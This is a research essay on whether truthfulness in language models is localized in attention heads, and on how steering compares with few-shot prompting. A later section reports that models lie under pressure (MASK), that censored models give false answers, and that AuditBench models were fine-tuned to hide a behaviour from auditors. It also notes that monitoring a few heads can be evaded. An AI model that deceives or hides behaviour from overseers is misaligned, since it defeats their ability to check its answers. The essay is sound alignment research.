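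Yin and colleagues suggest that the selected heads may have very specific functions. Another possible explanation is depth. The heads selected for each task cluster in neighbouring layers, and in the Llama models the clusters for different tasks lie at different depths. Heads borrowed from another task may therefore all be at the wrong depth for truthfulness, whereas a random set includes heads at many depths. But Yin and colleagues also tried drawing the same number of heads from each layer, and this did worse than drawing uniformly from all heads. That would not be expected if random heads worked better because they covered more layers. Drawing random heads from the same layers as the borrowed ones would separate the two explanations.

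Repeating the selection with another random seed gave approximately the same heads, while the sets selected for different tasks had fewer than a third of their heads in common. This repeatability doesn't show that only the selected heads would work.

### Reconciling the two experiments

The studies differ in almost every part of the design.

| | Wang and Veitch | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
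| Model | Alpaca-7B | Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B |
| Heads edited | 16, or 1 | 16, 32 or 48 |
| Edit at each head | Trained vector, strength varies by token | Trained vector, constant |
| Training questions | About 490 | 326 |
| Random draws | 16 sets, 24 single heads | One score per model |
| Score used to compare heads | Mainly True\*Info | MC1 |

The choice of score accounts for part of the disagreement. Wang and Veitch found random and chosen heads about equal on True\*Info, but they also saw a small advantage for the chosen heads on multiple choice. The small gaps on Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B fit that finding. A preference loss also trains the model to rank fixed true answers above fixed false ones, which is nearly what MC1 measures. If some sets of heads let training lower that loss further than others, the difference should therefore appear on MC1 before it appears in what the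 model writes. Yin and colleagues also tested generation and found that LOFIT raised True\*Info on Llama 2-7B from 33.1% to 58.9%, but they compared it with random heads only on MC1.

The number of heads explains very little. Random heads did well on Gemma-7B, where 16 were tuned, and badly on Llama 2-7B, where 32 were. Gemma's heads are twice as wide, so both edits trained 4,096 numbers in total. On Llama 2-7B, tuning about 10% of the heads instead of 3% lowered LOFIT's MC1 from 58.1 to 56.3.

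A more likely cause is the kind of edit. LOFIT adds the same vector at every token, while Wang and Veitch's edit can adjust its strength using outputs from the whole layer. The choice of heads should matter less for an edit that can adapt more.

A later comparison in *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. *REAL* chooses heads with a small neural network trained on each head's outputs, then steers them with either ITI's averaged vectors or LOFIT's trained ones. The table shows the change in MC1 when these heads replace the ones each method normally uses.

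| Model | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 32.9 to 39.3 (+6.4) | 58.1 to 59.6 (+1.5) |
| LLaMA-7B | 27.4 to 34.3 (+6.9) | 54.5 to 55.9 (+1.4) |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 32.8 to 37.0 (+4.2) | 59.6 to 60.9 (+1.3) |

Changing the heads made three to five times as much difference when the vectors were untrained. Zhan and colleagues also scale the shift at each head by the head's relevance, which may explain part of the larger gain. LOFIT's own heads also had less room for improvement because they already came from training. Even so, we would expect this pattern if good head selection mainly makes up for poor vectors. Untrained steering outside truthfulness gives similar results. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), random heads in vision-language models did not reproduce the gains of the selected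 ones.

Random heads recovered only 63% of the gain in Llama 2-7B, even though it has the same layout as Alpaca-7B. The cause could be the constant strength, the smaller training set, the different score or one bad draw of heads. Training LOFIT offsets at about 20 random sets of heads and scoring both MC1 and True\*Info would narrow this down, and would take little compute at this model size. There also seems to be no direct replication of Wang and Veitch's experiment on a current model.

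### Writing in a behaviour the head never held

A defender of localization can object that training an edit at a random head may install a behaviour that had nothing to do with that head before. In that case, the success of random heads would show how powerful training is but give little evidence about where the model's own truthfulness comes from.

This is geometrically plausible because whatever a head adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer. One head can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional stream. If that subspace is randomly oriented relative to the most useful direction, it contains on average $128/4096=1/32$ of that direction's squared length. To produce a given push along the useful direction, the head needs a vector about $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ times longer than one pointing straight along it. Neither IPO nor LOFIT's loss penalizes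 length directly, so training can use the longer vector as long as its side effects do not spoil the answers.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found some evidence that installing new behaviour in an attention channel is harder than amplifying what the channel already does. Amplification moved the intended words in 88 to 91% of trials. A head's output is a weighted average of values from many positions, which dilutes changes to those values. This dilution does not affect ITI, LOFIT or Wang and Veitch's edits, because they all add their vector after the averaging.

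Random heads may be good substitutes for chosen heads, but the type of component edited still matters. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into edits of individual components, got larger gains in truthfulness from editing attention than from editing feed-forward blocks in both models it tested. Editing only feed-forward blocks also gave a worse balance between truthfulness and general usefulness than editing attention.

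Wang and Veitch can accept most of the objection, because it also weakens the original argument for localization. If training an edit can produce truthful answers at a head that never held truthfulness, then a successful edit at the chosen heads is no evidence that those heads held it either. Edits at the chosen heads would also have to work better than edits at random ones, and in this experiment they had almost no advantage. The objection therefore leaves intact their main conclusion that a successful edit by itself provides little or no evidence of localization.

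They also make a stronger claim, that localization "clearly fails" in this example and that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable. The objection does succeed against this claim. Even if the unedited Alpaca's truthful answers depended on a few heads, later layers could still respond to an edit trained at other heads, so random heads could still do well. The experiment rules out the idea that truthfulness can be controlled only from the chosen heads, but it doesn't show which heads the unedited model relies on.

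Two experiments could help measure how much of the effect training adds to the heads, rather than draws from what they already represent. The first would train the same kind of edit at the same random heads towards a behaviour that no one expects them to represent, such as ending every answer with a particular word. If that worked equally well, success at a head would not be evidence that the head has a specific connection to truth. The second would train only multipliers, as in LOFIT's first stage. A multiplier can amplify or suppress what a head already produces, but cannot add a new constant signal. If multipliers worked as well at random heads as at the chosen ones, the idea that training added the effect would be a much weaker explanation.

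Removing heads avoids the problem more completely, because setting a head's output to zero adds nothing to the model. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) describe earlier work in which removing a few heads badly damaged performance on one task but left unrelated tasks largely intact. They then searched for heads whose removal improves performance. Removing at most three heads raised the accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic questions not used in the search. A removal test for truthfulness should therefore allow for both gains and losses, because some heads may promote misconceptions. Several of the truthfulness edits in *Steer2Edit* worked mainly by suppressing attention heads, which gives some reason to expect such heads.

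### The precedent of stored facts

Research on editing individual facts had already found that locating a fact in a model doesn't necessarily show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether the layer where a fact seems to be stored is the best layer to edit. It used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already reproduced correctly.

The study located facts with Causal Tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", until the model no longer gives the right city. It then restores the clean internal state at one place and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The study changed facts with ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to a feed-forward matrix in a single layer. ROME's edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

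If tracing finds the right place to edit, edits should work best where the tracing effect is largest. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

ROME succeeds almost everywhere except in the last layer, so much of the variation that the layer explains probably comes from that one failure, and little is left for tracing to predict. The study's other experiments used four editing methods on several problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left plenty to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

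The study hypothesizes that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". An edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. Wang and Veitch's single-head results fit the same explanation, applied to truthful answers instead of a stored fact.

How well tracing predicts the best place to edit may depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison on models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the tracing effect and edit success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had declined. These figures compare averages over layers, whereas the GPT-J study compared individual facts, so the high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict it. Tracing may identify a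 generally good range of layers without identifying the best layer for a particular fact.

### What "localized" could mean

Wang and Veitch describe two extreme senses of localization. In the weakest, a behaviour is localized at a place if some edit there can change it, so any successful edit is enough to show localization. In the strongest, the place is unique, or at least necessary. They allow that there may be useful senses in between, but see none that would apply to a location that does no better than a random one.

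Their argument holds for meanings that concern editing. Other meanings call for other evidence.

| Meaning | Suitable test | Evidence for truthfulness at the probe-chosen heads |
|---|---|---|
| An edit here can change the behaviour | Train an edit here | Yes, but also at many random heads |
| Edits work better here than elsewhere | Make the same kind of edit at random heads | Clear for untrained shifts, small or uncertain for most trained edits |
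| The unedited model relies on this place | Disable it and compare with disabling random heads | Wang and Veitch and Yin and colleagues did not test this |
| The behaviour can be controlled only from here | Look for another place that works | No, in Alpaca-7B |

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, makes a related distinction for fine-tuned models and gives it a mathematical form. Copying some of a fine-tuned model's activations into the original model, on the same input, reveals which components carry the new behaviour. Whether training can reproduce the behaviour by changing only those components is another matter. If $R$ is the average loss on the task, the best local edit satisfies

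$$R_{\text{local edit}}\le R_{\text{fine-tuned}}+L\,(\delta+\varepsilon).$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much the outputs with copied activations differ from the fine-tuned model's, $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best local edit is from reproducing the copied activations, and $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the outputs. A good location makes $\delta$ small, and a sufficiently flexible edit makes $\varepsilon$ small. When both are small, a local edit is certain to work. However, an edit that works well at some location does not imply that the fine-tuned model's behaviour passes through that location.

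Asiaee's experiments also separate the two. In a 410-million-parameter model fine-tuned on biomedical questions, copying five components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the probability of the reference answers. When Asiaee trained small adapters in different places, each with exactly the same number of parameters, their performance depended on more than placement.

This kind of copying can't show where truthfulness is localized in Wang and Veitch's experiment. Asiaee proves that if fine-tuning changed only certain components, copying those components reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. Each of the five successful single-head edits would therefore appear perfectly localized, each at a different head. The method would only identify the head that the experimenter had edited, not where the original model stored anything.

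The choice of meaning matters for monitoring. Watching a few heads for signs of untruthful answers requires something close to the strongest meaning to hold, because otherwise a change at an unwatched head could alter the answers unnoticed. Wang and Veitch's results with single heads show that such changes are possible in Alpaca-7B. A much weaker meaning is enough for choosing a convenient place to add a vector.

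## Comparing the shift with few-shot prompting

The few-shot control tests whether ITI improves truthfulness more than putting its labelled examples in the prompt would. It compares the usefulness of the two methods, so neither outcome settles where or how the model represents truth.

### The comparison on LLaMA-7B

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues gave each method 5% of TruthfulQA, or about 41 questions, because a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. They averaged the scores over three runs.

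| Method | True\*Info (%) | True (%) | Informative (%) | MC1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.5 | 31.6 | 97 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 77 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 89 | 25.9 |
| Few-shot prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Few-shot prompt and ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 96 | 32.5 |

The few-shot prompt scored 6.0 points higher than ITI on True\*Info, almost entirely because its answers were more informative. About one in nine of ITI's answers was uninformative, compared with almost none of the prompted answers. The two methods produced almost the same share of true answers, so they are about equally good for a user who only wants to avoid falsehoods.

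The few-shot prompt raised the MC1 score by 6.8 points, while ITI raised it by 0.2 points, or about two questions. Adding ITI to the prompt did not change the score further.

Li and colleagues don't report how much the few-shot scores varied between runs. ITI's True\*Info had a standard deviation of about 5 points in their comparison of directions. If ITI's score varied as much here, its average over three runs would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, not counting any variation in the prompt's score. The prompt's 6-point lead is therefore suggestive, and the 1.9 points that ITI added to the prompt's score could easily be noise.

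Every method, and the "no change" baseline, started from the same standard prompt. It tells the model to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, then gives six trivia questions with answers. ITI's 13-point gain therefore came on top of an explicit instruction to be careful, which makes it more impressive than a gain over no prompt. The few-shot row measures what TruthfulQA examples add to a prompt that already contained other examples.

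#### Two traps in reading the table

The prompt's 49.5% is not directly comparable with the random direction's 31.2%, even though the unsteered scores are identical, because the two experiments used different protocols. Li and colleagues took heads and vectors from half of the questions at a time when comparing directions, but from only about a twentieth here. ITI's True\*Info was about the same in both experiments (42.3% and 43.5%), but its MC1 gain was 3.1 points with half the questions and 0.2 with a twentieth. To compare a few-shot prompt with a random direction, an experimenter would need to run both on the same splits.

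The main text and the appendix also disagree on the number of examples. The main text gives 5% of the questions for this comparison, but the appendix gives 10% of the samples for the few-shot prompt. If the appendix is right, the prompt may have had twice as many questions as ITI. Or both methods may have had 10%, if ITI used 5% to train its probes and another 5% to rank the heads, as it did in the search for the best strength. The 10% figure is doubtful, though, because 82 examples at 25 to 30 tokens per question and answer would probably overflow LLaMA-7B's context of 2,048 tokens. Since the paper doesn't resolve this, anyone repeating the comparison should state the exact number of examples each method received.

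### Making the comparison fair

ITI gets more labelled answers than a few-shot prompt does from the same questions. Each TruthfulQA question comes with about seven reference answers, so 41 questions give ITI roughly 300 labelled answers, while a few-shot prompt normally shows one true answer per question. An experimenter could add a second prompt that also shows false answers, marked as false. This prompt would come closer to using the same information as ITI, but the model might imitate the false answers.

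Every condition should use the same base prompt, because its wording alone can change how often a model declines to answer. Li and colleagues used the same base prompt whenever they generated answers but left it out when recording the head outputs for ITI. This difference between recording and generation matters more when steering is combined with few-shot prompting, because a vector computed without the examples may work less well once they are in the context.

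Both methods also need tuning on questions that are not used for the final score. ITI needs its strength and number of heads tuned, and the prompt needs the number, choice and order of its examples tuned. Comparing a single untuned prompt with a shift chosen from dozens of settings favors the shift. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tuned every method on 10 questions and tested it on 90 others. They found that 16 examples worked best and that adding more made the prompt less effective, so filling the context with examples does not guarantee the strongest prompt.

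Repeated runs should draw a new set of labelled questions each time and give the same set to both methods. If $S_{s,r}$ and $S_{p,r}$ are the scores of the shift and the prompt on draw $r$, the quantity to report is the average of

$$d_r=S_{s,r}-S_{p,r},$$

with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the $d_r$ divided by the square root of the number of draws. Pairing the runs in this way removes some of the variation that comes from an unusually good or bad set of questions.

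A few-shot prompt needs its own control, just as a truthful direction needs a random one. The obvious choice is a prompt of the same length whose examples are unrelated to truthfulness. Casademunt and colleagues ran this control with random chat requests and answers, and honesty still rose notably. They attribute most of the prompt's effect to earlier conversation filling the context, which seems to weaken the model's tendency to refuse. Without this control, they might have attributed the whole gain to the examples' truthful content.

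Example answers take up context and add computation to each request, though a server can store the processed prompt and reuse it. An ITI shift adds almost no computation once the experimenter has stored it as bias terms, but it requires access to the model's internals. So even if the two methods are equally accurate, a developer who serves many short requests might prefer the shift, and someone who uses the model through an API might prefer the prompt.

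### When the prompt and the shift are combined

Running the prompt and the shift together shows whether their gains add up. Let $S_0$ be the unsteered score, $S_p$ the score with the prompt, $S_s$ the score with the shift and $S_{ps}$ the score with both. The interaction is

$$I=(S_{ps}-S_p)-(S_s-S_0).$$

$I$ is the gain from adding the shift to the few-shot prompt minus the gain from the shift alone. If $I$ is near zero, the two methods' gains are roughly additive. If $I$ is negative but the combination still beats each method alone, the gains overlap. If the combination scores below the better of the two methods, one method is reducing the other's gain.

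On LLaMA-7B, ITI raised True\*Info by 13.0 points when used alone and by 1.9 when added to the few-shot prompt, so $I=-11.1$. The truth rate is easier to interpret because it doesn't include informativeness. The table compares the observed truth rate for the combination, 53.5%, with the rates predicted from the separate results under three simple assumptions.

| How the two effects combine | True answers expected with both |
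|---|---|
| The gains add up | 67% |
| Each method corrects false answers independently of the other | 62% |
| Both methods correct exactly the same answers | About 50% |

The middle figure assumes that the two methods correct false answers independently. Each method alone left about 74% of the originally false answers false, so together they would leave about 55%, or 37.6% of all questions. The observed result is much closer to complete overlap than to independence, although run-to-run variation makes its exact position uncertain.

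We would expect overlap if the examples and the shift work through the same mechanism. The examples might move the chosen heads' outputs towards the "true" side, and ITI would then add little. But overlap could also arise because some misconceptions are easy to correct by any method, so that two unrelated methods fix the same answers. Or a shift strength that works well with the base prompt could be too large once the examples are present, in which case retuning the strength might recover more of the gain.

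Results from the same paper make it less likely that a 7-billion-parameter model simply knows too little to score much higher. Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, scored 51.5% on True\*Info without steering, about the same as LLaMA-7B with the few-shot prompt, and ITI raised its score to 74.0%. So a high starting score doesn't by itself prevent ITI from helping. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Vicuna's fine-tuning may have taught it new facts and its steering vectors came from half of TruthfulQA.

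Comparing the vectors wouldn't settle the question. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), a study of steering methods that mimic the effect of a prompt, found that methods acting on every layer learned quite different vectors from one another, even in layers where the steered activations closely matched the prompted ones. Two interventions can thus produce similar activations with dissimilar vectors, so a low cosine between ITI's direction and the change caused by a prompt would not prove that they work differently. There is also no settled theory to rely on. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which treats the two methods together, acknowledges that it is unclear precisely why activation steering works.

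A more direct test would block the suspected shared route. With the few-shot prompt in place, the experimenter replaces each chosen head's output $a$ with

$$a+\big(m_0-\langle a,\theta\rangle\big)\theta,$$

where $m_0$ is the head's average position along the truthful direction $\theta$ without the examples. This cancels whatever the examples did along $\theta$ and leaves the rest of the output alone. If the prompt's gain disappears, and the same operation along random directions leaves it intact, the prompt depends on the direction that ITI uses. If the gain survives, the examples have another route to the answer.

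### Prompting against steering on other behaviours

Newer comparisons mostly favour prompts. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model include each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to ordinary requests. An AI judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to choose the steering strength for each concept and measured the result on the other half. The table averages their scores over the two layers they steered in each model.

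| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Probe direction | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting did much better on the larger model, while the steering methods did not improve. As on LLaMA-7B, a trained vector steered better than a mean difference, which steered better than a probe direction. The mean difference and the probe were among the best methods at detecting concepts in a text, so here too they were better at detection than at steering.

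These results don't transfer directly to truthfulness. The prompts were instructions written by another language model, with no example answers. Naming the Golden Gate Bridge in an instruction is enough for the model to mention it, but telling the model to be truthful doesn't give it the true answer. Many of the concepts were also tied to particular words. Wu and colleagues added their vectors to the residual stream at a single layer, not to selected heads.

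Steering can match prompts on some behaviours. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for a prompt to Llama-3.1-8B. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and the prompt scored 89.1. The paper suggests this is because a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot easily supply knowledge that is not active in the context.

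Truthfulness depends on both disposition and knowledge. When a model has learned the correct answer but repeats a popular misconception, the error is partly a matter of disposition, which a vector could plausibly change. If the model never learned the answer, a fixed shift can at most make it decline to answer. Example answers to other questions don't supply the missing fact either, so this account gives no strong reason to expect few-shot prompting to outperform the shift on TruthfulQA.

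### Honesty in newer models

Current work measures honesty, meaning whether a model says what it believes, more often than factual accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that most leading models scored well on truthfulness tests but often lied when pressured. A method that makes a model more honest may therefore do little to improve its TruthfulQA score, because wrong answers on that test often seem to be misconceptions rather than lies.

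Casademunt and colleagues ran the closest recent counterpart to Li and colleagues' comparison. They asked Qwen3 models about topics the models were trained to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often gave false answers but sometimes correct ones, so they had at least some of the relevant knowledge. The few-shot prompt contained 16 TruthfulQA questions with correct answers that the same model had written. For steering, the researchers added the mean difference in activations between honest and deceptive instructions, computed from 306 pairs.

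Few-shot prompting was among the most reliable methods, along with fine-tuning on honest answers and having the model continue plain text outside its usual chat format, but steering was not. The result shows that truthful answers about everyday misconceptions can help on unrelated political questions. It doesn't show which method makes better use of the same labels, because the prompt and the vector came from different data. The prompt also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, whose honesty scores had been below 30%. Casademunt and colleagues did not try steering on these models because of their size.

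In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable recent results for steering. They computed an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios in which the model has to report its own mistake. Their two main methods act only on tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, instead of adding the same vector at every token. One moves such a token to a fixed point on the honest side, and the other reflects it across the boundary. On MASK, the fixed-point method raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and the reflecting method to 75.5%.

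Herbster and colleagues compare these figures with a 2025 evaluation of honesty methods by Wang and colleagues (a different group from Wang and Veitch), which found that steering had only a weak effect and that fine-tuning did better. Steering cut the rate of dishonest answers by 15% in that evaluation and by about 60% with the fixed-point method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the larger reduction to better training data and a careful choice of layer. That is plausible, but the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

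The MASK gain is measured against the unsteered model, not against a prompt that asks for honesty or shows honest examples, so it doesn't show whether steering beats prompting. The fixed-point method also lowered answer quality on ordinary requests. An AI judge preferred its answers to the unsteered model's only about 9% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The reflecting method stayed near 42%, so it is more usable despite its smaller gain on MASK.

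Another of their experiments does include an honest prompt, though only as a reference point. The honest and dishonest versions of each system prompt differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. Without steering, the honest version scored about 93 out of 100 for honesty and the dishonest one about 23. Steering the model while it followed the dishonest prompt raised the score to between 62 and 77, so changing the instruction worked better than steering against it.

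However, a developer cannot always change the instruction, because an attacker may have written it or the dishonesty may come from training. Herbster and colleagues tested the second case with AuditBench, a set of models fine-tuned to conceal a hidden behaviour. An investigating AI agent uncovered the behaviour in roughly 80 to 90% of cases when it could steer the model towards honesty, and in about 43% when it could not. This is better evidence for steering than the MASK result, because the agent without the steering tool could still question the model. The evidence would be stronger if the agent had also tried a tuned few-shot prompt, which worked well on the censored Qwen models.

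## Telling truthfulness apart from caution and style

A vector that only made a model more hesitant could pass every random control described so far, because random directions have almost no component along hesitancy or negation, just as they have almost none along truthfulness. ITI's lead over random directions on TruthfulQA shows that its vector captures something relevant to the test, which may or may not be truth. To find out, an experimenter has to compare it with vectors that represent meaningful alternatives, such as hesitancy or negation.

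### Features that go along with truth

ITI's vector picks up anything that is more common in the true reference answers than in the false ones. Suppose that a feature $k$, such as opening with "No", adds a vector $s_k$ to a head's output, and that it occurs in a share $p_k^+$ of true answers and $p_k^-$ of false ones. If these contributions simply add up,

$$\mu_+-\mu_-=t+\sum_k\,(p_k^+-p_k^-)\,s_k ,$$

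where $t$ is the part that reflects truth itself.

Namjoo and colleagues found that 25% of true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The coefficient for negation is the difference, 0.19, but the negation term can still make up much of the vector. If a negation moves a head's output three times as far as truth does, and at right angles to it, the negation term is 0.57 times as long as $t$. After ITI scales the sum to length one, the vector has a component of 0.87 along truth and 0.50 along negation, and ITI adds both at every token.

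Shuffling the labels can't rule out rival explanations, so each needs its own check. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to wording as well as to truth, so a vector that carried only wording would still beat vectors built from shuffled labels.

| Rival explanation | What the steered model would do | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Reply "I have no comment" more often | Count answers that are both true and informative, and rerun without the prompt's invitation to decline |
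| Hedging | Qualify its claims, so that fewer are strictly false | Require the correct fact in the answer, and add questions whose popular answer is true |
| A careful persona | Write like a sceptical expert on every topic | Steer with a vector for that persona, computed without truth labels |
| Wording of the reference answers | Open with "No" and write longer answers | Recompute the vector from true and false answers matched on wording and length |

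Most TruthfulQA questions invite a misconception, so a model can usually doubt or contradict the premise safely. The same habit would lower accuracy on questions whose popular answer is true, which makes those questions useful for distinguishing it from truthfulness.

### Declining to answer

Li and colleagues acknowledged that ITI trades informativeness for truthfulness, and they counted how often the steered model replied "I have no comment". In the run whose answers they print, the truth rate on LLaMA-7B rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, which is about 187 more true answers. The informativeness rate fell from 96.7% to 93.3%, so uninformative answers rose from about 27 to 55. Refusals can therefore explain at most 55 of the 187 extra true answers, and probably closer to 28.

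The results on later models are less favourable. Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the answers of two Llama 2 models steered with ITI. The last column below gives the lowest share of answers that could be both true and informative, given the two published rates. It assumes that every uninformative answer was counted as true, as "I have no comment" is.

| Model | True (%) | Informative (%) | True\*Info (%) | True and informative, at least (%) |
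|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 to 54.5 | 96.7 to 93.3 | 30.6 to 50.8 | 28.3 to 47.8 |
| Llama 2-7B | 35.7 to 52.3 | 92.7 to 81.4 | 33.1 to 42.6 | 28.4 to 33.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | 38.6 to 46.9 | 93.9 to 78.5 | 36.3 to 36.8 | 32.5 to 25.4 |

On Llama 2-13B, ITI raised True\*Info by half a point, but the share of answers that were both true and informative may have fallen by seven points. More answers became uninformative than became true, so refusals could account for the whole rise in the truth rate.

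The vector may pick up a tendency to refuse directly from its training data. For some TruthfulQA questions, the reference answer is "I have no comment", so refusals contribute to the average for true answers.

In *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a score that gives refusals less credit than correct answers. They count a response as truthful if it is correct or a refusal, but as accurate only if it is correct. The score is the geometric mean of the two rates, so a model that always refused would score zero.

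On this measure ITI helped much less. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried five strengths for each model and reported the best result, which favours ITI. Even so, ITI raised the TruthfulQA score only from 45.1 to 49.9 on Llama2-Chat-7B and from 52.4 to 52.8 on the 13-billion-parameter version, and lowered it from 43.1 to 41.5 on Vicuna-7B. Li and colleagues' own evaluation had shown a gain of 22.5 points in True\*Info on Vicuna. The scoring may not be the only reason for the difference, because Fatahi Bayat and colleagues steered along the probe direction, which also did worse than the mean difference in the original experiments.

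### Judge errors and the 2023 criticism

In a 2023 forum discussion of the ITI paper, a reader who went through its sample answers estimated that GPT-judge had misclassified perhaps 10 to 20% of them. The reader also thought much of the improvement was stylistic. The steered model seemed humbler and more focused on facts, as if it had taken on the persona of someone careful who avoids unsupported claims. A model with that persona could do well on TruthfulQA without any separate direction for truth.

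The same reader worried that people would treat the paper as proof that models contain a clean concept of truth, and added that Li and colleagues don't claim this. Another participant went further than the paper, calling the results strong evidence that simply adding a truth vector works.

Some of the printed answers support the complaint about the judge. *Inference-Time Intervention* lists answers as having changed from false to true under steering, but in at least two of them, one about Mozart and Salieri and one about pavement cracks, the steered model replaced one false claim with another.

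A few bad labels don't necessarily inflate the gain. Let $r$ be the real share of true answers, $m$ the share of true answers that the judge marks false, and $f$ the share of false answers that it marks true. The reported truth rate is

$$r(1-m)+(1-r)f .$$

If the judge's error rates $m$ and $f$ are the same with and without steering, the reported gain is $(1-m-f)$ times the real one. A judge that errs 10% of the time in each direction would therefore understate ITI's gain. The reported rise from 31.6% to 54.5% is about 23 points, but the real gain would be about 29.

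The reported gain is too large only if the judge is more lenient towards steered answers, which could happen if careful wording makes false answers look true. Suppose that $f$ is 10% without steering and 30% with it, while $m$ stays at 10%. The real gain is then about 14 points, and the judge mislabels about 22% of the steered answers, slightly above the top of the reader's estimate. To explain the entire gain, judge errors would have to affect about a third of the steered answers. They could therefore account for much of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

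Lin and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy on answers from ordinary models, but steering may produce a kind of answer the judge has rarely been given. Li and colleagues also checked the judge themselves. The useful check here is to have people mark steered and unsteered answers as true or false without knowing which are steered, then report $f$ separately for each group. With an error rate around 20%, about 125 false answers per condition would be enough to estimate the difference in $f$ to within 10 percentage points.

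### The wording of the true answers

In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), TurnTrout (Alex Turner) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* (2025) that they had written many reference answers as paraphrases of one another to help with marking free-form answers. A model that sees all the options together can therefore often find the true one by picking the odd one out.

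This weakness doesn't affect MC1 as ITI experiments compute it, because the options never appear together in the model's input. It may still affect the steering vector, because ITI averages over the same reference answers. A misconception with five paraphrases counts five times in the average for false answers, along with any phrasing they share.

The most direct remedy is to match truthful and untruthful answers in style. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built pairs of truthful and untruthful answers with the same style, logic and length. They also built pairs with the same meaning but different styles, such as plain and Shakespearean English. A vector from the matched truth pairs should contain little style, though matching can only remove features the experimenter thought to match.

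Shen and colleagues needed both sets because steering a model towards a style often made its answers less truthful. In their example, a model steered towards Shakespearean style gave a false answer in archaic wording when asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans.

They traced the problem to heads whose outputs reveal both style and truth. In these heads, the cosine between the average style difference and the average truth difference was larger in absolute value than in other heads. When the two directions came from different heads, they were nearly perpendicular. The published p-value for the comparison between kinds of head, 0.0011, is too small for the reported test statistic of 2.7. That statistic gives a p-value of at least about 0.007, which would still be fairly good evidence of a difference.

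If a style vector can disturb truth at a shared head, a truth vector can probably disturb style there too. This is awkward for ITI, since it chooses heads by how well they reveal truth and ignores what else they carry. An experimenter can remove the style component using the same projection that Shen and colleagues apply. Let the columns of $V$ be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the main style differences at a head. The corrected direction is

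$$\theta'=\frac{(I-VV^\top)\,\theta}{\lVert (I-VV^\top)\,\theta\rVert}.$$

If steering along $\theta'$ works as well as steering along $\theta$, those style features don't explain the gain. If it works worse, the experimenter should also remove a random subspace of the same size, since any projection might weaken the steering. If removing the style subspace does more harm than removing the random one, the result is still ambiguous, because some of what distinguishes true answers may lie in the style subspace.

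Shakespearean English is also a much more obvious style than the slight hedging in TruthfulQA's answers. A test of the forum reader's suggestion should use a $V$ derived from pairs that differ in hedging or negation.

### A careful persona

A persona vector is a stricter control than a random vector. The experimenter asks the model to answer as a sceptic or a careful expert and computes the average change in activations, without using true or false labels. The experimenter then steers with this vector at the same heads as ITI. If it raises True\*Info as much as ITI does at equal KL, the truth labels have added little.

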